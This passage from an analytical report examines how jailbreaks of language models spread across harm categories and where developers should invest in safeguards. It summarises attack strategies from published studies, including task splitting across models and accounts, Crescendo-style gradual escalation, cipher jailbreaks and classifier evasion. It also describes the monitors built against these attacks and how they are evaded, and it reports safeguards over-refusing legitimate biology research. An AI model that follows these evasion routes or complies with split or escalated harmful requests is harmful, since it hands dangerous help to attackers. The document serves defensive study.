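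The distinction depends on both how harmful the answers are and how many kinds of request the technique works on. It doesn't clearly cover a technique that works in many harm categories but gets only mildly harmful answers in each. Such a technique would look minor in any one category, but it might show that the refusal training shared by all of them had failed.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

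After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for rating jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

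| Axis | What earns a high score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes attackers well beyond the tools they already have |
| Breadth | The same technique works on many targets, tasks or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into an attack takes little effort or skill with language models |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find |

The total determines a provisional level, which the assessor can raise but not lower. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however broad or easy to use it is.

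Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would rate as severe. The same jailbreak today would get CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw. By the same reasoning, the Amazon jailbreak would presumably also get CJS-0 if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything it unlocked.

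The scale is poorly suited to assessing cross-category transfer because it measures breadth only within cyber. A technique that works on ten types of cyberattack would get the same breadth score as one that works on those ten and also on biological weapons and fraud, even though the second is clearly more worrying.

It could also miss a jailbreak developed in a weak category. For example, a technique might reliably overcome Claude's refusals about fraud and hate speech while the classifier still stops its cyber requests. That technique would get CJS-0 because it provides no cyber capability, but an attacker could later combine it with a separate way past the classifier.

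Assessors could correct for this under a provision that lets them raise the level of a jailbreak if combining it with other open findings makes the risk materially worse. This seems to cover a refusal jailbreak paired with a way past a classifier. It isn't clear whether assessors could use the provision once a capability gain of zero had ended the scoring. They would also have to know about both findings and recognise that they could be combined.

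Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale and want developers to extend it to other catastrophic risks. Separate scales for biology and chemistry would fill a gap, but they wouldn't measure transfer between harm categories unless assessors also recorded how many categories a technique worked in.

Anthropic divides jailbreak reporting in a similar way. Anyone can send it a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing a confidentiality agreement, and can publish the jailbreak after agreeing the timing with the company. Its programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks accepts only selected researchers, who must sign a confidentiality agreement. Someone whose technique worked in both areas would have to deal with two sets of rules.

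### Claims of jailbreaks that work across categories

Shortly after Fable 5's release, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" it. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny reported obtaining useful answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives. The security company 0DIN blamed this jailbreak for the government's action, but Anthropic and the officials who spoke to Fox Business attributed the action to Amazon's findings. 0DIN also claimed that eleven jailbreaks it already knew about worked on Fable 5.

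Anthropic replied that some of Pliny's examples had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It also argued that talking a model out of its refusals doesn't disable the separate classifiers that guard against the most serious risks. Pliny may therefore have found a real weakness in the model's refusals that worked across several harm categories, while the classifiers remained effective. The published screenshots can't confirm this because they don't show how the system responds to requests for seriously dangerous help in each category.

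In July 2026, a researcher working with colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute described seven jailbreaks of large language models. The jailbreaks produced answers about petrol bombs, methamphetamine and uranium enrichment for weapons, according to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report. Two of the seven worked on Claude, and Anthropic marked them as resolved. The researcher has since said that one of the two still worked with the same prompts when they retested it shortly before Anthropic's stock market listing.

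That range of subjects suggests that some of the techniques are not tied to one harm category. But the examples come from several models and seven techniques, so they don't show that any one technique worked on all three subjects in Claude, let alone in every harm category.

Independent tests have not confirmed a jailbreak of Fable 5 that works in every category. None of the 1,500 attacks in FAR.AI's leaderboard was universal in even one domain on that model. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) used automated attacks to test Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Both models resisted most attacks, and most of the successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's responses. Fable 5 can be jailbroken on some requests, but the technique that works may differ from one request to another.

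The lack of public confirmation is weaker evidence because some researchers cannot speak freely. Participants in Anthropic's programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks need the company's consent to disclose what they find, even after the flaw is fixed. If one of them had found a technique that worked in every category, outsiders might not know.

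## Dangerous help assembled from less protected answers

The Amazon researchers finished by hand the work Claude Fable 5 had started. Attackers can extend this approach to get dangerous help without carrying over a jailbreak from a weak category. In task splitting, they divide a forbidden task into parts that look harmless or fall in weaker categories, then combine the answers. In gradual escalation, they gradually move a conversation from mild requests to severe ones.

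Better refusals would do little to stop splitting, because every answer it uses may be one the model should give. In gradual escalation, the earlier answers help the attacker obtain a final answer the model should have refused.

### Combining two models

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) studied attackers who use two models, a capable one that refuses harmful requests and a less capable one with few safeguards. Many harmful tasks have some parts that are hard but innocent and others that are harmful but easy. The attacker gives the hard parts to the capable model and the harmful parts to the less capable one.

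For some tasks, a person decided how to split the task. For others, the less capable model wrote three harmless tasks related to the harmful one, and the capable model solved them. The less capable model then used those solutions as examples when it attempted the harmful task.

| Task | Less capable model alone | Capable model alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code with a deliberate vulnerability | 3.3% (Llama 2 70B) | 0% (Claude 3 Opus) | 42.7% |
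| Hacking scripts | 10.8% (Mixtral 8x7B) | 1.5% (Claude 3 Opus) | 21.5% |
| Explicit images, three types of scene | 2% to 12% (Stable Diffusion 1.5) | 0% to 1% (DALL-E 3) | 14% to 54% |

Except for DALL-E 3, each figure for a model working alone is the better of its results from attempting the whole task at once and from splitting the task and doing every part itself. Splitting alone therefore doesn't explain the gain. The combination also did better at writing posts meant to turn people against a politician, though GPT-4 simulated the people.

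GPT-4 judged the code and scripts, and the models tested are now old. But success generally rose when either model was replaced by a better one, so newer models could make the problem worse. The attack didn't use any weak category on the capable model. It sent the harmful parts to another model that would do them anyway, so stricter refusals on Claude 3 Opus would have changed little.

### Splitting questions that models refuse

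Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, compared splitting with jailbreaks on 50 multiple-choice biology questions. They chose questions that safety-trained models refused and less capable open models usually got wrong. A small open model split each question and combined the answers, and every attack could query the target model up to 12 times. These are the shares of questions answered correctly:

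| Target model | Asked directly | Gradual escalation | Best single-prompt jailbreak | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 13.0% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 20.7% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 52.7% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 53.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 86.0% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Splitting had its largest lead on GPT-5, the model that resisted jailbreaks best. Better protection against jailbreaks may therefore push attackers towards splitting instead of stopping them.

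The 50.6% overstates what GPT-5 contributed, because the small model could have guessed some answers correctly without help. An answer also counted as correct when several capable models agreed on it, which is a weaker test than having experts check it.

GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the smaller questions in an earlier version of the attack, evidently because many still looked sensitive. Stricter refusals might reduce the attack's success further, but they would also block more ordinary biology questions. When models would have answered the original question directly, splitting it gave worse results than asking it whole.

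Researchers have also applied splitting to AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) divides 253 harmful agent tasks into an average of six subtasks each and uses three safety classifiers to check whether each subtask looks harmless on its own.

### Monitoring accounts and groups of accounts

A filter that reads one request at a time may have too little evidence to recognise a harmful task split across several requests. Brown and colleagues scored detectors by the chance that they rate a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but 0.60 on split requests. Training it on examples of the attacks raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

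They then tried judging users instead of single requests. Their monitor kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and gave them to a language model to assess together. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, this raised the score on split tasks from 0.71 to 0.86. But attackers who added many harmless requests were harder to catch without also flagging innocent users.

An attacker can also spread the parts over several accounts. In one such case, which Anthropic reported in 2025, attackers running an espionage campaign against thirty targets split their work into small, innocent-looking tasks for Claude. Anthropic identified the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions.

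In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built an attack of this kind and a defence against it. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b solved none of a set of hard cybersecurity exercises alone, but 36.7% to 40.0% when it supervised copies of GPT-5.2 that each received only a narrow, ordinary-looking task. A standard monitor caught nearly every attack split up within one conversation, but only about 20% of those spread across separate conversations.

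Their defence groups similar requests from different accounts as they arrive. When a group contains enough suspicious activity, a language model reviews the related conversations together. One test had 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one and counted an attack as caught if the monitor blocked any of its harmful requests. When each monitor wrongly interrupted about 1.47% of harmless conversations, the new one caught 65.8% of attacks and the standard one caught 55%.

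That error rate is high for a large service. At that rate, about 400 of 27,200 harmless conversations would be wrongly interrupted, more than the 272 harmful conversations mixed in with them. The advantage over the standard monitor also shrank as harmless traffic grew, and the researchers say the problem remains unsolved.

The monitor unexpectedly caught ordinary jailbreaks as well, because attackers reused variants of the same prompt across accounts. It might therefore detect people practising jailbreaks in a weak category, if the developer monitors that category too.

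Grouping works less well when nothing distinguishes an attacker's requests from other people's. Suppose ten people with new accounts each ask for the same harmless piece of code, and only one of them will combine it with other pieces to make something dangerous. A developer that can't tell them apart must block all ten to be sure of stopping the attacker.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, tested ten policies under such conditions. They allowed each policy to block at most 1% of harmless requests for the same pieces and 0.5% of unrelated requests. Every policy either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded those limits. The researchers conclude that developers need something beyond the requests themselves, such as reliable links between accounts or a cost for opening new accounts.

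### Gradual escalation

Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, introduced an escalation attack called Crescendo. The attacker starts with a harmless question about the subject, then repeatedly asks the model to build on its own answers. Many-shot prompts also fill the conversation with earlier answers, but the attacker invents those answers.

The researchers tried Crescendo by hand on seven models of the time, using ten tasks that ranged from illegal activities to misinformation and hate speech. With up to four attempts per task, they succeeded in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task, though two of them triggered a separate output filter.

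After ChatGPT had written a racist manifesto, they also got it to add a second forbidden element in the same conversation, copyrighted text in one trial and profanity in another. These trials moved from a grave category to milder ones, so they don't show that compliance in a weakly protected category leads to compliance in a strongly protected one.

An attacker who escalates also gets several chances to succeed. To test whether the extra attempts alone explain escalation's success, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, compared it with repeated rewording of the same harmful request. On GPT-4o, asking once succeeded 12% of the time, rewording 18% and escalation 71%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 5%, 9% and 44%.

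In a second experiment, they kept the number of turns the same and changed only the order and severity of the preliminary questions. The attack succeeded 82% of the time on Llama-3 when the questions became increasingly harmful, compared with 46% when they stayed mild. On Vicuna-7B, both approaches succeeded 96% of the time, so escalation mattered less on a model that was easy to jailbreak.

Protection against single prompts may not carry over to conversations. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) examines a version of Llama-3-8B whose defence had held unfamiliar single-prompt attacks to an average success rate of 3.8%. Automated Crescendo attacks, which are multi-turn, succeeded 54.2% of the time. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that even the harm categories most resistant to single prompts became more vulnerable in six-turn conversations.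 A developer who tests a category only with single prompts can therefore overestimate how well it is protected.

### Whether earlier answers weaken later refusals

Escalation could work because each answer makes the model more willing to give the next, but the answers also help the attacker decide what to ask. *D-Judge* (2026) describes a defence that rewrites answers, without changing their meaning, to mislead the automated judge that guides an attack. Rewriting only the first answer substantially reduced the attack's success, which suggests that escalation works partly because the attacker gets feedback.

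Attackers may not always need a multi-turn conversation. *M2S* (2025) condenses jailbreak conversations into single prompts, which often worked as well as the originals or better. The people who wrote those conversations may still have needed the model's answers to develop them. *MT-JailBench* (2026) adds that one multi-turn attack may outperform another simply because it has a larger search budget.

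Answering a harmless question first can even make a model less compliant. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) tested nine models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on requests for a negative opinion about a type of institution. Compliance fell by 3.7 to 34.5 percentage points on all nine when the model had just answered a factual question on the same topic. Dai and Patel also found that harmless examples in a prompt made some models less likely to answer harmful questions.

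A previous refusal had opposite effects on different models. After refusing a more extreme version of the request, Opus 5 complied with the milder one 65.8% of the time, up from 29.3% when asked directly. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 24.7% to 1.7%. These were mild requests, and the effect on Opus 5 did not carry over to refusals from public benchmarks, so the results are weak evidence about dangerous help.

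Long conversations can overcome some refusals but not others. In *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs* (2026), one model tried to persuade another to write essays against the scientific consensus. The share of conversations that had produced such an essay rose from 6% after the first turn to 26% after the third, but two more turns added only about 2 percentage points. On some topics, the models refused throughout.

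The evidence for escalation is therefore strongest when the attacker moves from mild to severe requests on one subject. None of these experiments tested in isolation whether helping with fraud, for example, makes a model more willing to discuss biological weapons later in the same conversation. A monitor that reads the whole conversation could in principle detect either kind of escalation, but a task split across accounts can be detected only if the developer links the accounts.

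### The jailbreak tax

Getting an answer is only part of what an attacker needs, because the answer may be wrong. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured how much accuracy a model loses when an attacker jailbreaks it:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / normal accuracy

Jailbroken accuracy is measured only on requests that the model answered. If a model normally gets 80% of questions right but only 60% when jailbroken, the tax is 25%.

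Judging whether dangerous instructions are correct requires experts, so the researchers used questions with known answers. They made models refuse mathematics or biology questions, then jailbroke the models. Some attacks barely lowered accuracy, but one that reworded the questions reduced accuracy on school mathematics by about 90%. An attack's success rate did not predict how much it lowered accuracy. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, two attacks got answers to more than 99% of questions that mixed mathematics with harmful subjects, yet attacks on that model lowered accuracy by up to 26%.

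In that study, larger Llama models did not lose less accuracy than smaller ones when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) found a different pattern after testing 28 jailbreaks on Claude models with five science benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when allowed to reason at length. Most of these jailbreaks disguised the text with a cipher, which more capable models were better at decoding. This may explain part of the disagreement, since an attack that instead distorts the question could mislead even a very capable model.

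The tax also depended on the task. Averaged across all models, it was 12.0% on a biology test that relied mostly on recall and 21.8% on a science test that required more reasoning. In a preliminary test on a longer task for an AI agent, a version of Opus 4.6 trained to comply with every request lost 40%.

But the strongest attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, lowered Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%. This automated attack on classifiers, which the UK AI Security Institute described, evaded Anthropic's biology classifier on 92% to 100% of test prompts across three Claude models. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise developers who argue that a model is safe not to rely on jailbreaks making it less capable.

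The tax still limits what an attacker can learn in an easy category. A jailbreak that produces fluent hate speech shows that the model will comply, but not whether it can still reason accurately about chemistry. Suppose the same jailbreak also gets answers to 60% of technical requests, on which the model is normally right 80% of the time. A tax of 25% would cut that accuracy to 60%, so the attacker would get correct help on 36% of requests and might not be able to tell which answers to trust.

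## When a weakness spreads and where defenders should spend

Across the eight cases, what passed from one harm category to another ranged from a string of meaningless text to a retrained model. Most of the researchers were not trying to measure cross-category transfer, so their designs differ in how well they separate it from other explanations, such as an attack that is strong everywhere. For each case, this table gives the test that bears most directly on transfer:

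| Test | What carried over | From and to | Models | Dedicated safeguard | Does the design isolate transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial suffixes, by Wertheizer and colleagues | A suffix built on one request | One of five categories to six | Mistral-7B | None | Partly, with only 15 suffixes |
| Many-shot prompts, by Anil and colleagues | Invented examples of compliance | Every category but one to the one left out | Claude 2.0 | None described | Yes, but another model wrote the examples |
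| Refusal directions in a vision-language model | A direction used as a defence | One of five categories to the other four | LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | Yes, for a defence |
| Fine-tuning, by Kabir and Tiganj | Changed parameters | One of six categories to 16 | Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B | None | Yes, for training but not for prompts |
| Ready-made jailbreaks, by Timm and colleagues | The same 1,500 attacks | Among five grave domains | Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes, at least in biology | Partly, with no mild categories |
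| Constitutional Classifiers, by Cunningham and colleagues | Jailbreaks aimed at the classifiers | Within chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Claude models | Yes | No |
| The June 2026 dispute | A way of asking for code fixes | Within cyber | Claude Fable 5 | Yes | No |
| Task splitting, by Brown and colleagues | Answers to smaller questions | Harmless-looking biology to refused biology | GPT-5 and four others | Not tested separately | No |

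Every test that clearly separates the source category from the target used a model without a dedicated safeguard, so the best-controlled evidence covers only the shared layer. Most of what is known about heavily guarded categories comes from the results of attacks on commercial products.

### What lets a weakness spread

A weakness spreads most easily when two categories rely on the same protection. Orgad and colleagues provide some of the clearest evidence that harmful answers on many subjects depend on the same small part of a model. Overlap between the categories is unlikely to explain their result, because they checked by hand that no request they used belonged to both.

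Extra caution about grave subjects helps less under attack if it comes from this layer. In the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, systems gave unsafe responses to 3.65% of ordinary prompts about indiscriminate weapons, compared with 17.71% for hate. Under jailbreaks, no category had a rate below 14.78%, so the rate for indiscriminate weapons at least quadrupled.

How far a weakness spreads also depends on how much control the attacker has over the model. Someone who can retrain it can weaken its refusals across all harm categories, as Microsoft did by training on a single request for fake news. An attacker who can only write prompts needs one strong enough for the harder category, and a prompt that barely works on fraud will probably fail on pathogens.

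Some techniques also depend on the subject of the request. A role-play that suppresses refusal could work for almost any request, but asking a model to fix code instead of reviewing it has no obvious equivalent in chemistry. Many-shot prompts have a related limit. Examples of discrimination alone did not help an attacker with questions about deception, but examples from a mixture of categories did.

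A dedicated safeguard stops a weakness from spreading to the category it protects if the attack didn't have to get past that safeguard in the weak category. This probably explains why hundreds of jailbreaks worked in four domains on Grok 4.5 but none were universal in biology. Missing knowledge also stops the spread, because a model can't explain what it never learned, even if it no longer refuses.

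Neither barrier makes a guarded category safe from attacks that begin inside it. Cisco researchers gradually steered conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and got information about biological weapons within five turns, according to *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, The Next Web's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. Success rates across 15 models ranged from 8% to 88%. The account doesn't establish how useful the answers would be to someone building a weapon, but it suggests that an attacker may do better by starting with mild biology questions than by reusing a jailbreak from the fraud category.

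### Guarding the gravest categories first

Anthropic is the clearest example of a developer that puts the gravest harms first. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it judged that misuse there could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimates that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It made a similar choice in cybersecurity, moving staff from other teams in the month before the launch to double the number of people working on cyber safeguards.

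The same policy leaves other harms with weaker protection. Anthropic says its cyber classifiers don't cover fraud and scams unless they involve malware or another cyber element. It says separate classifiers cover some of the excluded topics but doesn't specify which.

There is good evidence that concentrated effort works. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two models released six months apart and found that, for certain categories of request, one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other. Greater capability alone doesn't make models this resistant. According to Davies, scores on capability benchmarks explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks. SpaceXAI's progress in biology between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5 also suggests that a developer can protect one category without first fixing the others.

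One objection is that attackers can change models. Timm and colleagues found that the cost of breaking leading models varied more than a hundredfold, and they warn that someone refused by one model could "shop around" for another. A developer that guards well against biological misuse may then protect its own product without doing much for the public. But this supports common standards more than spending the money on hate speech, because an attacker who changes models still wants help with biology.

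A second objection is that someone has to decide in advance which harms are grave. Ming, Chen and colleagues describe this problem in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), a study of a classifier that the Chinese company Sangfor sells to protect language models. Some of the failures they found involved undisguised requests, such as a bank's customers asking for help with gambling, which the classifier had never learned to block. A developer that protects only a short list of categories will have no dedicated safeguard against a new danger outside that list.

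### Strengthening the shared layer first

The case for starting with the shared layer is that one improvement can protect every category, including those nobody has thought of yet. No leading developer appears to rely on this alone, but several invest in it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes OpenAI's move from training models to refuse towards training that focuses on whether the answer is safe. The researchers compared two models that differed only in this part of their training, and two OpenAI products, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, that also differed in many other ways. They generally saw similar patterns in both pairs.

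Defences of this kind do seem to work across categories. The direction-based defence in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* worked about as well on categories it had not learned from. *SafeSwitch* (2025) reports a similar result for a component that produces refusals when a model's internal signals indicate danger. Training the component on only one of two collections of unsafe requests also made the model safer on unfamiliar kinds of request, though training on both worked best. The collection with the wider variety of harmful requests gave better protection outside its own data, which suggests that a developer should include mild categories when training the shared layer, even if it cares mainly about serious ones.

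However, the shared layer is hard to repair quickly. Ming and colleagues point out that refusal training is expensive to update because it is part of the model's parameters, and that it provides no second defence once an attacker gets round it. A small separate classifier is much easier to retrain.

General training also doesn't guarantee that protection is strongest where harm is greatest. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* found that 67% of requests for terrorist content stayed blocked when the model's system prompt was varied, compared with only 12% of requests for malicious software. A developer worried about cyberattacks would need to address them specifically.

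### Repairing weak categories because attackers practise there

The third policy is to fix weak categories so that attackers can't practice in them. Few people openly advocate it, and no developer seems to have made it a priority, but the reasoning is plausible. Timm and colleagues rewrote the public jailbreaks they collected because they expected developers to have patched the exact prompts. They think "the underlying mechanism" is what transfers. An attacker could learn such a mechanism in a weak category and then build a new prompt around it.

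But even if one developer strengthened its weak categories, attackers could still practise on open-weight models or imitations of the target.

Weak categories might even be useful to a defender who watches them. Peng, Michael and colleagues raise this possibility in *Rapid Response* (2024), a study of how quickly developers can block new jailbreaks. They argue that fast patching works better if people jailbreak models on requests that do little harm, such as repeating a swear word, before they try dangerous ones, because the early attempts give the developer time to respond. On this view, monitoring a weak category closely may be better than spending heavily to strengthen it.

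Monitoring has its own drawbacks. Anthropic keeps customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days to study and stop jailbreaks, a policy it admits has hurt its relations with customers. It would have to examine conversations about mild harms as well as serious ones to catch attackers practising.

### An allocation example

The two-layer model makes it possible to compare the policies with numbers. Let each category have a harm weight w, which is the harm that would result if every attempt in that category succeeded. It reflects both how serious the harm is and how often people attempt it. With s and d again standing for the chances of getting past the shared layer and the dedicated safeguard,

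expected harm = w × s × d, added up over all categories

These invented values describe a model with a good classifier for biology and nothing but refusal training elsewhere:

| Category | w | s | d | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 25 |
| Fraud | 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
| Hate speech | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total | | | | 30.5 |

Biology still accounts for 82% of the expected harm, although attacks on it succeed only 2.5% of the time. Halving s in every category would reduce expected harm by 15.25, and halving d for biology would reduce it by 12.5. Completely closing the weakness in hate speech would reduce it by 0.5.

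If all three cost the same, the developer should improve the shared layer. Its lead over the biology classifier is small, though, and comes entirely from fraud and hate speech, since either change halves the harm from biology. The shared layer stops being the better choice once halving s costs more than 1.22 times as much as halving d. Suppose the costs are 3 units for the shared layer, 1 for the biology classifier and 0.5 for hate speech:

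| Change | Harm saved | Cost | Harm saved per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve s everywhere | 15.25 | 3 | 5.1 |
| Halve d for biology | 12.5 | 1 | 12.5 |
| Close hate speech | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The classifier now comes first by a wide margin. The case for it is even stronger when a developer has no biology classifier at all. With d at 1, the total harm would be 505.5, and adding a classifier with a d of 0.05 would reduce it by 475. To get the same reduction from the shared layer, the developer would have to cut s from 50% to about 3% in every category. This may be why developers built their first classifiers for the most serious harms.

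Repairing the hate speech weakness looks like poor value unless it also makes attacks on other categories less likely to succeed. Each percentage point it took off s in both biology and fraud would save another 0.6, including 0.5 from biology. To match the 12.5 saved by a better biology classifier, the repair would have to lower s in both categories by 20 points, from 50% to 30%. That would be a large drop, and nobody has measured how much the repair would lower s.

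The ranking also depends on whether the two layers fail independently. Imagine 1,000 attacks on biology, of which 500 get past the refusals and 25 also get past the classifier. Better refusals might stop 250 of the 500 but none of the 25, because the attacks that get past both layers are the most sophisticated. Halving s would then save nothing in biology and only 2.75 in the other two categories, and d among the remaining biology attacks would double to 10%. At the other extreme, better refusals might stop all 25, and the saving would be 27.75.

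A developer can make the same mistake with a classifier. If the developer tests the classifier on every attack they can find, the results may improve because the classifier has learned to catch attacks that the model would have refused anyway. Only testing the classifier and the model together shows how much harm an improvement prevents.

The harm weights matter at least as much as any of this. If fraud is so common that its weight should be 100 instead of 10, its expected harm rises to 50, twice that of biology. A fraud classifier as good as the one for biology would then prevent 47.5 of that harm, more than any other option. Guarding biology first makes sense only if a developer is confident that the severity of a biological attack outweighs the much larger number of people who try to commit fraud.

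### The price in false refusals

The costs discussed so far leave out the people whose legitimate requests a safeguard blocks. Anthropic's August 2026 revision of Fable 5's biology classifier gives some idea of how large that group can be. The revision cut the number of requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%, so for every 100 requests still passed on, the original rules would have passed on about 670.

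Many of the extra requests came from people with ordinary questions. Anthropic expects the change to help doctors, nurses and users who want to understand a symptom, interpret a laboratory result or study biology. It says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests and dual-use ones, which could serve good or bad ends. It did not publish what share of harmful requests each version missed, so it's unclear from the revision how much safety, if any, the broader rules had added.

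Safeguards still hinder professional biologists. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design continue to go to Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional research or drug development. The Next Web reports that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. Stricter safeguards can therefore lead to deaths as well as inconvenience, though the account doesn't describe any resulting harm.

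Extending dedicated safeguards to every category would multiply refusals and computing costs. Cunningham and colleagues' final system flagged 0.05% of Claude's traffic for one group of weapons-related categories. Eight largely separate classifiers with that rate would together flag about 0.4%, slightly more than the 0.38% refusal rate that, along with higher computing costs, made the 2025 version hard to deploy. The real total could well be higher, because fraud and hate speech are closer to everyday conversation than nerve agents are, and novelists, moderators and fraud investigators have good reasons to ask about them.

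False refusals can also reverse the ranking in the allocation example. Suppose the shared layer's stricter refusals everywhere inconvenience people by the equivalent of 6 units of harm, and a stricter biology classifier does so by 2. The shared layer then prevents a net 9.25 units of harm and the classifier 10.5, so the classifier is the better choice even if both cost the developer the same.

### Training on a few new jailbreaks

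Developers might avoid some of these trade-offs through rapid patching, which means observing a new jailbreak and quickly training safeguards to block similar ones. Peng and colleagues tested how much a developer could learn from one successful example of each of six attack strategies. They asked a language model to write 1,000 new prompts in the style of each example, aimed at a range of other harmful requests. They then trained a classifier on these prompts and harmless ones, and adjusted its threshold to keep the overall refusal rate about the same.

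On average across three models of the time, the retrained classifier cut the success rate of the same strategies by a factor of more than 240. It cut the success rate of modified versions by a factor of more than 15. These included many-shot prompts with more examples and requests encoded in Morse code instead of another cipher. Most of the benefit came from the extra prompts. Attacks succeeded about 12% of the time without them, compared with 1.3% with all 1,000.

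This doesn't establish that a patch for one harm category also protects against attacks in others. The test requests differed from those in the training data, but both came from AdvBench, which mixes categories, and the study gives no results by category. The new prompts also applied each technique to many different requests before the classifier was trained on it. Any protection across categories could have come from that variety.

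Ming and colleagues deliberately build this variety into their training data. When Sangfor's staff confirm a new jailbreak technique, they give an automated system at least 30 examples of it. The system infers the technique's rewriting rules and applies them to requests from ten harm categories. It rejects any batch of training data that doesn't cover all ten. It also applies the rules to harmless requests, so that the classifier doesn't learn to block everything written in an unusual style.

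A new kind of harm requires a different procedure, in which the system writes examples only from the new category and pairs them with harmless requests on the same subject. For gambling, a harmless request might be for ways to discourage people from betting. The two procedures suggest that a defence against a form of attack can cover many categories if the training data do, while a defence against a harmful subject has to start with examples of that subject.

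The system has handled most updates to Sangfor's classifier since April 2026. It took 16 to 24 hours to adapt to a new threat, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. Over two months it dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without anyone taking over. Sangfor's classifier is small and serves business customers, so these times may not apply to a leading developer's biology safeguards, which need more careful testing.

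*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a classifier that needed a median of two training updates to reach its best performance against a new attack, but 38 in the slowest case. Attacks that encoded the request or translated it into Zulu were among the harder ones to learn.

If patches do carry over, a jailbreak used to write hate speech could help protect biology. The developer would rewrite the technique for pathogen requests and train the biology classifier on the result before anyone tried it on biology. Weak categories could then serve as an early warning if the developer monitors them. This monitoring wouldn't help against an attacker who practises elsewhere and arrives with a finished method. Peng and colleagues caution against relying on patches alone where a single answer could do great harm, because the first successful attack may come before the patch.

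### Recommendations and official guidance

Timm and colleagues recommend several layers of protection, so that one can catch what another misses. They suggest that developers should:

- monitor the model's private reasoning, which may reveal that it is about to comply even when it disguises the final answer;
- monitor its internal activations, which can be harder to fool than a filter that reads only text;
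- screen requests and answers with independent filters that take account of earlier turns and common codes;
- train the model to put the developer's instructions above the user's, so that a user can't switch off its safety rules;
- test combinations of jailbreak techniques, and turn any that succeed into templates for later tests.

Training a model to rank instructions strengthens the shared layer. The three kinds of monitoring could protect every category or only a few, depending on what the developer trains the monitors to find. The recommendations therefore don't settle which categories should come first, but FAR.AI's test favours chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. These are the only categories covered by its Minimal Standard, a set of common attacks that FAR.AI expects any leading model to withstand. A developer could meet that standard and leave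 defences against fraud and hate speech as weak as before.

Timm and colleagues justify this choice partly by arguing that developers have worked hardest on biology and cybersecurity, so safeguards that fail there are probably weak elsewhere too. But passing in biology is little evidence of how well a model's safeguards work against fraud. The standard also leaves out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which take more resources but are often more effective against well-protected models. FAR.AI therefore treats the standard as a minimum and does not claim that a model that meets it is secure.

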